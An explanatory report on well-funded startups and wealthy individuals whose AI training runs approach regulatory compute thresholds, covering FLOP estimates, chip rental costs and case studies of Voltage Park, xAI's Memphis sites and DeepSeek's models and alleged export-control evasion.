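# Well-Funded Startups and Wealthy Individuals as AI Developers Near Regulatory Compute Thresholds

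## Who these developers are and what a threshold-scale training run costs

AI companies train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The amount of computation those chips perform is a fair guide to how capable the model will be, and since 2023 several governments have used it in their AI rules. A developer whose training run exceeds a set amount, called a *compute threshold*, takes on duties such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that these thresholds let regulators target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies and individual researchers, who cannot afford that much computation.

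At late-2026 prices, renting enough chips to cross the European Union's compute threshold costs roughly $15 million to $30 million. The developers who can afford this but aren't technology giants make up a middle tier, which includes some small companies and individuals.

### The middle tier

A middle-tier developer has the money for a *threshold-scale run*, a training run that comes near or passes a compute threshold, but lacks three other things. The money can come from investors or a private fortune.

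A middle-tier developer rents or buys a few thousand AI chips, perhaps a few tens of thousands. The *hyperscalers* (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) each own data centres that hold hundreds of thousands or more. The developer also has only a handful of security staff, where a hyperscaler has whole departments. No government owns the developer, counts it as a strategic asset or would take its side against a foreign regulator.

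The label has no legal standing or precise boundaries, and companies can outgrow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began as startups, but Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that together they had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third. One of Epoch's estimates is that the chips then in service were equivalent to 12 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit of comparison. A training run at the European threshold uses about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, or about one in 4,000 of those chips.

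Volunteer groups are below the middle tier and have almost no budget for hardware. Their members lend their own chips to a shared training run over ordinary internet links. The groups depend on *distributed training*, which means training one model on chips at several sites.

### How regulators measure a training run

The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure the whole of the work, while FLOP per second measure how fast a chip gets through it. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

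training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The chips multiply by the parameter and add the result to a running sum, which is two operations, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

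Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward the total.

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can test a model for them before it exists. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. Compute also tracks performance, since a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as training compute, data and model size increase together.

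Practical abilities improve less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues cite early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could barely add or multiply until training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to pass-or-fail scoring. Pistillo and colleagues reply that pass or fail is often what matters, as with whether a car crashes.

The proxy has weaknesses. The same article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, so a model under the threshold today may match one that was well over it two years ago. Developers have also shifted effort from the initial training run, or *pre-training*, to later refinement. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor.

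Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should work as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that regulators need a way to update it. European law already allows for something similar, as the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in classing it as a systemic risk.

### The lines themselves

| Threshold | Source | Status | Effect above the line |
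|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal, November 2025 | Ban on training |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | In force | Presumption of systemic risk, with notification and safety duties |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | In force | Status of "frontier developer", with transparency and incident-reporting duties |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |

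The lowest proposed threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they consider setting it too high a far worse mistake than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a 10^24 FLOP model considerably more capable by the time a treaty took effect. Two open models that they count as near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, already exceed the limit, at about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

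The draft treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Under such a treaty, middle-tier developers could not carry out the threshold-scale training runs that define them.

Under current laws, reporting mostly means telling an authority about a model. In the EU, a developer notifies the Commission when a model has reached the threshold or is going to. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In California, a developer publishes documents about how it handles risk and reports serious safety incidents to the state.

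President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters as well as training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A cluster was a set of chips in one place, with links fast enough to train one model together, and companies had to report it if its theoretical peak reached 10^20 FLOP per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal requirement to report clusters appears to have replaced it.

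The cluster rule would have missed most of the middle tier of developers. A cluster needs 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format, to reach a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second, but 29,000 can finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

### What the chips cost

An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. But chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, so 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. That leaves 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 2,900 H100s running for 100 days. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs $14 million to $21 million. A run with ten times the compute costs ten times as much, not counting the extra engineering difficulty of a larger cluster.

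Those hourly rates were normal in 2024 and 2025 but somewhat low by late 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks the posted prices of dozens of cloud providers. In early November 2026, the median price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $7.99 on demand, and the B300 cost $9.32 on demand or $5.02 reserved. Both newer chips have about 2.25 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit training, so at the same utilisation a run of 10^25 FLOP on either chip needs about 3.1 million chip-hours, or about 1,300 chips for 100 days.

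| Chip and hourly price | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 | $1.4 million | $14 million | $140 million |
| H100 at $3 | $2.1 million | $21 million | $210 million |
| H100 at $3.26 (reserved, November 2026) | $2.3 million | $23 million | $230 million |
| H100 at $3.92 (on demand, November 2026) | $2.7 million | $27 million | $270 million |
| B200 at $7.99 (on demand, November 2026) | $2.5 million | $25 million | $250 million |
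| B300 at $5.02 (reserved, November 2026) | $1.5 million | $15 million | $150 million |

Rented on demand, the B200 costs only about a tenth less than the H100 for the same work, while the reserved B300 costs about a third less. Skilled engineers can cut the cost further by training in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's theoretical speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation in their cost estimates. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million on B200s at the November price.

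Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides one outside check on these calculations. Epoch AI infers from test scores that Anthropic used about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, which would cost $50 million to $75 million at $2 to $3 per H100-hour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the model cost "a few $10M's" to train. That is roughly consistent with the estimate, given that Epoch's method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

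The choice of supplier can affect the cost of a run more than the choice of chip. Sarı found the H200, an H100 with more memory, renting for between $2.09 and $13.78 an hour. At those prices, the same 10^25 run would cost between $15 million and $96 million. S&P Global Energy launched daily reference prices for chip rental in late 2026, saying that buyers cannot easily compare offers.

### What else the developer pays for

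A developer that needs 2,900 chips for 100 days generally has to rent them for longer. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also brokers such deals, reports that most rentals run for at least six months, that large providers prefer a year or more, and that smaller AI labs mostly sign for one to three years. In March 2026 a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.35 per chip per hour. At that rate, 2,900 chips cost $60 million for a year, and the provider typically wants a quarter of that in advance. For a 10^26 FLOP run on the same schedule, the commitment is about $600 million. Buying 2,900 H100s costs more, about $90 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, before electricity or a building.

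A developer also needs compute on the other 265 days. It tests designs on small models first, some runs fail, and after pre-training it has to refine the model and then serve it to customers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for estimating training compute, and that published figures generally leave out this other work and cover only the final pre-training run.

The EU's wider definition counts the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so a developer whose final run falls slightly short of 10^25 may still exceed the threshold. Compute used to serve customers does not count, though for a popular model it can eventually far exceed the compute used in training.

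Even developers with enough money may be unable to get chips, though hyperscalers have this problem far less. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s, and reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The big labs were renewing old contracts and also taking the shorter rentals that smaller companies rely on. By November Sarı could confirm availability for 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings, though a listing gives little indication of how many chips are available.

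### Why the tier grows

The cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run fell until late 2025 and then rose, contrary to the usual argument that better chips and falling rents make a fixed threshold cheaper to reach every year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for one-year H100 contracts, from which the cost of the run can be calculated. In the first half of 2023, H100s rented for $2.70 to $3.40 an hour, or $19 million to $24 million for the run. By October 2025 the rate had dropped to $1.45 to $1.95, or $10 million to $14 million for the run. By April 2026 the same run cost $15 million to $19 million.

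Rents kept rising after that, though the data firms disagree about how fast. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Silicon Data figures that put the B200 at just under $5 an hour in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn Data figures showing increases since January of 120% for the B200, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, effective 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Reaching the threshold therefore became more expensive in 2026, and anyone who argues that the cost is falling steadily has to account for that. Over a longer period, newer chips and 8-bit training still lower the cost, as the reserved B300 shows.

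Falling compute prices would have the opposite effect on a threshold set in dollars, because a training run of a given size could drop below it. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. At the lowest 2025 rental prices, an H100 run of that size would have cost $101 million. If prices had been another two cents per GPU-hour lower, the bill would not have covered the same model.

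Price is only one reason more models are crossing compute thresholds. Developers as a group also spend more each year, and as the largest runs move further above any fixed threshold, more ordinary runs exceed it too. In early counts, Epoch AI found two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and it counted more than 40 released in 2023 alone. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Its central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high cases of 61 and 528 for 2030.

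The central projection assumes that spending on hardware for the largest training run keeps roughly tripling every year until 2030. In the low case, spending levels off at about $30 billion for one cluster, and in the high case it reaches about $1 trillion by 2030. All three projections count only publicly known, notable models. In the central case, only 11 models released in 2030 would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Most qualifying models would therefore use less than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and a middle-tier developer might be able to afford one, though the leading labs also train smaller models.

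Epoch AI's list is the best public count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. It has 33 models, with another 22 that may belong on it. The list stops in mid-2025, and its count is a minimum. Six of the 33 come from three startups outside the best-known labs: Inflection in the United States, Mistral in France and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, in China. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, written for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months, and noted that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and member governments.

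The number of developers who could join them is harder to estimate. A startup that has raised $100 million can afford the $60 million contract for a 10^25 run if it spends most of its money on chips, but it cannot afford a run anywhere near 10^26. Dozens of AI startups now raise $100 million in a year. Any of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires could also pay for the 10^25 contract with 6% or less of their wealth, but only a handful are publicly known to have bought AI chips on that scale.

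## Voltage Park and xAI: individuals who paid for their own clusters

Jed McCaleb and Elon Musk have both publicly used private wealth to buy computing power for AI. McCaleb made his money in cryptocurrency, and in 2023 a charity he founded paid for about 24,000 H100s to rent out. Musk's company xAI has bought far more chips since 2024 and trains its own models on them, though other investors provided much of the money. xAI outgrew the middle tier within about two years of its founding.

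### Voltage Park

McCaleb co-founded Mt. Gox, Ripple and Stellar, three early cryptocurrency ventures. At the end of October 2023, a new cloud company, Voltage Park, announced that it had 24,000 H100s worth around $500 million and would lease them to businesses, according to w.media's *Nonprofit purchases $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023). Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reports that the company belongs to the Navigation Fund, a nonprofit McCaleb founded, rather than to McCaleb himself, and that any profit goes to the fund.

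The price is less certain than the number of chips. If the total was $500 million, each chip cost about $21,000, a third less than the price Scher and colleagues assume. Coinlive later put the Navigation Fund's grant to Voltage Park at $900 million, or $37,500 per chip. The smaller figure may cover only the chips, and the larger one may include servers, networking and later purchases, but there doesn't seem to be a public breakdown. At the smaller figure, the purchase looks cheap in hindsight, since a year's rent on 24,000 H100s would come to $494 million at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour.

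Voltage Park planned to have the chips running by February 2024 at sites in Texas, Virginia and Washington. A later company profile, NeuronFeed's *Voltage Park*, lists six data centres. What a customer can train depends on how many chips share fast links. Sacra's *Voltage Park* puts the largest rentable cluster at just over 4,000 chips. The table gives training times for that cluster, the whole fleet and xAI's first site, assuming 40% utilisation and treating every chip as an H100.

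| Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Voltage Park's largest rentable cluster) | 72 days | 2 years |
| 24,000 (Voltage Park's original fleet) | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 (xAI's Colossus, first phase) | 3 days | 29 days |
| 200,000 (Colossus after doubling) | 35 hours | 14 days |

The whole fleet could therefore pass the European threshold in under two weeks, but only if someone trained one model across all the sites. A customer with one large cluster could pass it in about ten weeks but could not practically reach 10^26 FLOP.

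PYMNTS (2023) reported the purchase on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The 24,000 chips together have a theoretical peak of about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, or twice that in 8-bit. Even in one building, they would have fallen short of the order's reporting threshold of 10^20.

Voltage Park rents its chips to other developers. Its early users included two AI startups, Imbue and Character.AI, according to NeuronFeed. Neither McCaleb nor his fund is known to have trained a large model. Current reporting duties fall on whoever develops the model, so the purchase created no duty for McCaleb. In January 2026 the company completed a merger with Lightning AI, which makes software for building AI models. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Voltage Park, puts the combined value at more than $2.5 billion. Voltage Park says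 the merged fleet has more than 36,000 chips, including some newer B200s and GB300s. The Navigation Fund kept a significant stake, according to Coinlive.

### How xAI built and paid for Colossus

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its main product is the chatbot Grok. In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that the company would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. xAI called it Colossus. The company says that suppliers quoted 24 months for the job and that it finished in 122 days, then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days (IBTimes UK, *xAI's Colossus 2 AI Goes Gigawatt-Scale*, 2026).

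These are the company's own figures, and the 122 days cover only the time until the first cluster came online. xAI later gave a similar figure, 91 days, for the first cluster at a second site, Colossus 2. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* compares this with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. xAI was faster partly because it did not wait for the electricity grid. According to Gas Outlook, it brought in gas turbines on trailers while the local utility was still upgrading its equipment.

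Tech Digest's *EPA rules Elon Musk's xAI Memphis data centre used illegal power* (2026) puts the site's power at 150 megawatts at full capacity, enough for 100,000 homes. That figure fits the first 100,000 chips much better than the doubled site. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 200,000 of them would use 140 megawatts before cooling, networking or the rest of the servers.

Musk did not pay for all this himself. In May 2024, xAI announced a $6 billion investment round, with Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital among the investors. That was about twice the $3.1 billion that 100,000 H100s cost at the price Scher and colleagues give. IBTimes UK reports a later round of $20 billion. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts spending on AI data centres and chips at $12.7 billion in 2025, about 25 times the reported price of Voltage Park's chips. Morningstar reports in *SpaceX's IPO filing* that the AI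 business lost $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

So someone with enough money can get a threshold-scale cluster within months. xAI took about four months, and Voltage Park also planned on about four from announcement to deployment. But both had chips on order when Nvidia could supply them, whereas a buyer in 2026 has to join the queue that SemiAnalysis described. Musk could also raise billions from other people, which few billionaires can do for a new company.

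### When xAI left the middle tier

xAI probably left the middle tier around the start of 2025, when Colossus reached 200,000 chips. A middle-tier developer doesn't own a cluster of that size, and in February xAI released Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. The company was already borderline with 100,000 chips in the second half of 2024.

xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). The AI business is now also called SpaceXAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, as Fortune reports in *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). In June 2026 it offered 555,555,555 new shares at an expected $135 each, which would raise $75 billion, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

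By then the two Colossus sites together had about 1 gigawatt of power. The plan for Colossus 2 is about 860,000 GB300s, and Musk has spoken of 1.2 million chips by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). If a GB300 is 2.25 times as fast as an H100, as the B300 is, and all 860,000 ran as one cluster at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 hours.

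Like Voltage Park, SpaceX rents out capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. In the third quarter of 2026, AI brought in $7.5 billion of SpaceX's $14.58 billion revenue, according to ServerNews' *SpaceXAI грозит штраф $6,1 млн за строительство ЦОД в Миссисипи*.

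xAI gained a state backer as well. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked a federal court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against the company. It argued that the case threatened national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting, as Truthout reports in *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. No middle-tier developer could expect that kind of help.

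### How outsiders learned what was in Memphis

The lawsuit arose from the gas turbines, and most of what the public knows about them came from people outside the company. The fullest chronology is the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. This nonprofit law firm represents xAI's opponents in court, so its judgements are partisan, but other organisations confirm many of its dates and counts.

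Residents noticed the turbines in the summer of 2024. In August the centre asked the county health department for any permits covering the site, and the department had none. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. On 9 April the centre had the site photographed from a plane and counted 35 turbines. The city's mayor replied that only 15 were running, so two weeks later the centre sent up a thermal camera. Gas Outlook reported that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat.

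Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* incorrectly described 15 turbines as already permitted. The county did not approve them until July.

Much the same happened at the second site, Colossus 2, which is in Memphis but has its power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Neighbours there complained about turbine noise in November 2025, and journalists flew a thermal drone over the plant for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Researchers have since used a NASA satellite to estimate the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates, as Myers (2026) reports in *Study: Southaven Power Plant Emissions 19 Times Permit Level*. The comparison is loose because the permit covers a permanent plant still under construction, while the company has been running temporary turbines. SpaceX disclosed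 nearly $3 billion of spending on gas turbines in its IPO filing, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*.

A single site of this size is therefore very hard to miss. Its neighbours can hear it, and anyone who can hire a small plane can count its generators. But the images show only how much power is on site, from which an engineer could estimate the number of chips, but not which model they were training or how many FLOP had been used to train it. The evidence also comes from very large sites with their own power plants, whereas a cluster of 2,900 H100s, enough to reach the European threshold in 100 days, needs only about 4 megawatts. The public knows about Voltage Park's chips because the company advertised them.

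### What the regulators and courts decided

xAI mostly got what it asked for in Memphis. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice that it would sue xAI on behalf of the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation. xAI then removed 20 turbines, and in July the county approved the other 15. The county health department also held that "temporary" turbines need no permit. Opponents appealed, and in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot.

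In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency contradicted the county, stating that turbines need air permits even when they are portable or temporary.

Mississippi's regulator had taken the same position as the county. In July 2025 it told xAI that the Southaven turbines needed no permit because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile" and "temporary". xAI relied on that advice. The NAACP sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines, and by October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The regulator had meanwhile let some turbines run five months past their 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late.

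xAI made three arguments for dismissing the suit. It said the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that it is unconstitutional for private citizens to enforce the Clean Air Act. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three on 30 October 2026, as The Vanguard USA reports in *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Eleven days earlier she had turned down the Justice Department's request to end the case. The state regulator replied that her ruling doesn't bind it.

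The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether the turbines must stop in the meantime. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes her ruling as finding a likely violation. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*. The company says it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027.

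No court or regulator appears to have fined xAI over the turbines by early December 2026. The NAACP is asking for civil penalties of up to about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be nearly €3 million a day.

A second possible penalty concerns water permits rather than the turbines. It could reach $6.1 million, which is less than SpaceX's AI revenue every two hours, on average, in the third quarter. Mississippi inspectors found in July 2026 that the company had started building in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff, as La Nación reports in *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The state had not imposed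 a fine by late October, though some headlines called the possible penalty one. The company told investors it was cooperating and hoped to settle.

### Whether a company like this would skip a report

xAI ran generators without permits, which gives some reason to suspect that it would also leave a training run unreported. It asked for permission to run 15 turbines and then had 35 on site. In Southaven, it kept adding turbines after the NAACP threatened to sue, and it broke ground before it had the runoff permits. xAI seems to build first and settle with regulators later when waiting would cost it more than a fine.

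But a permit and a report create quite different incentives. A permit is required before work starts, so waiting for one can delay a whole data centre, and with a tenant paying $1.25 billion a month, even a short delay costs more than the runoff penalty. Notifying the European Commission about a model doesn't delay anything by itself. The safety duties that follow take money and staff time, so a developer might still want to avoid them, but the turbines are little evidence of how strong that temptation is.

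xAI also had official backing for much of what it did. Two regulators had taken the view that temporary turbines needed no permit, and the company defended that view openly in court. A developer that left a run unreported would have no such cover unless a regulator had told it that the rule didn't apply.

xAI boasted about Colossus and published its chip count, and there was no concealed training run. The dispute was over the generators outside. The closest thing to misreporting was the mayor's claim, made on xAI's behalf according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, that only 15 turbines were running.

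Biden's executive order, in force until January 2025, would be a fairer test. With 100,000 H100s, Colossus was at or above the order's reporting threshold for clusters. Any report would have gone to the federal government, and there appears to be no public record of whether xAI filed one.

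## DeepSeek and Megaspeed: privately funded buyers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike McCaleb and Musk, Chinese developers therefore have a reason to keep their chip purchases quiet, and American officials have a reason to look for those purchases. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trains models close to the European compute threshold. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out chips, much as Voltage Park does. Both have been accused of getting around the export controls.

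### How a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng and two university classmates founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In 2023 he turned the fund's AI research unit into a separate company, DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that the two companies say they acquired Nvidia's A100 and H800 chips before the US government cut off access to each. The A100 is one generation older than the H100, and the H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

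DeepSeek took no outside money for about three years. Liang still owned roughly 90% of it in spring 2026, according to RB.RU's *Разработчик DeepSeek увеличил свою оценку до $50 млрд*, so no outside investor had standing to ask where the chips came from or what the company trained on them.

That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang put in about $3 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights. Reuters could not independently verify these terms, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. By November the company had raised roughly another 100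 billion yuan at an implied valuation of $86 billion. Liang's stake had fallen to 67.4%, and DeepSeek was preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027.

DeepSeek clearly belonged to the middle tier in 2024. It has since raised more than $20 billion in six months, well above what xAI spent on AI data centres and chips in all of 2025. If DeepSeek is still in the middle tier, that is probably mainly because it can't buy AI chips freely.

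### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek became famous for training a strong model cheaply. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, or about 54 days. Training the model to handle longer texts and then refining its answers brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

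V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, slightly less than an H100 at 40% utilisation. At that rate the same cluster would have reached the threshold in about five and a half months, so DeepSeek already had enough chips in 2024 to cross it.

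The technical report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and smaller test runs. The figure also excludes salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. Buying 2,048 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give would cost about $64 million, eleven times the published figure. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a DeepSeek R1-series model, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training don't appear to include training that model.

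Estimates of what DeepSeek has spent on its whole fleet of chips come from outsiders and are rough. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, suggests that DeepSeek and three other Chinese labs have together probably spent billions of dollars on export-controlled chips. It doesn't give a separate figure for each lab.

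### V4-Pro and the European threshold

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026, and its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the pre-training compute of both.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
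| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 97% |

Counting only pre-training compute, V4-Pro falls 3% short of 10^25 FLOP. Closing the gap of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take roughly 210,000 hours on one H100, which would cost about half a million dollars to rent.

V4-Pro's true total is probably above 10^25, though it is far below 10^26. The rule of thumb behind the table ignores the compute used to compare each token with others in the same text, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on texts of up to a million tokens. It also ignores everything after pre-training, when DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The EU counts the compute used for this. V3's post-training used far too little compute to close the gap between the table's estimate and 10^25, but V4's is much more elaborate, and DeepSeek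 doesn't appear to have published a figure for it.

### The allegations about restricted chips

In early 2025 the US government was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third parties in Singapore, according to a Bloomberg News report cited by Fortune (2025). Singapore was then investigating servers that had gone to Malaysia, and its law minister said that nobody yet knew whether they had stayed there. Nvidia's sales figures had also raised suspicion. Its revenue billed to Singapore had risen tenfold in two years to $23.7 billion, although only 2% of its total revenue came from goods shipped to customers there. Nvidia said that customers book their invoices in Singapore but almost always have the goods sent elsewhere.

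A more specific accusation came on 23 February 2026, when an unnamed senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, which would breach US rules, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Straits Times carried the Reuters story as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

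Two former White House officials treated the claim as settled. In the longer version of the story, Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, Chris McGuire accused China's leading AI companies of "brazenly violating" the controls. But the story's only evidence is a statement from one anonymous official.

DePue's analysis in November was the first public technical evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips for V4. Before training begins, software fills a model with pseudo-random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training leaves a few of these numbers almost unchanged. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers in published models. V3 matched the H100 generation, as DeepSeek had said, while both V4 models matched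 Blackwell. The method was also correct for 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

The evidence of Blackwell chips is strong for V4-Flash. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a real B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers that DePue chose to test, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 could not reproduce them. The evidence is weaker for V4-Pro, where DePue considers a specially configured AMD chip very unlikely but hasn't ruled it out. Soha adds that the public code didn't include V4-Pro's data and that no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

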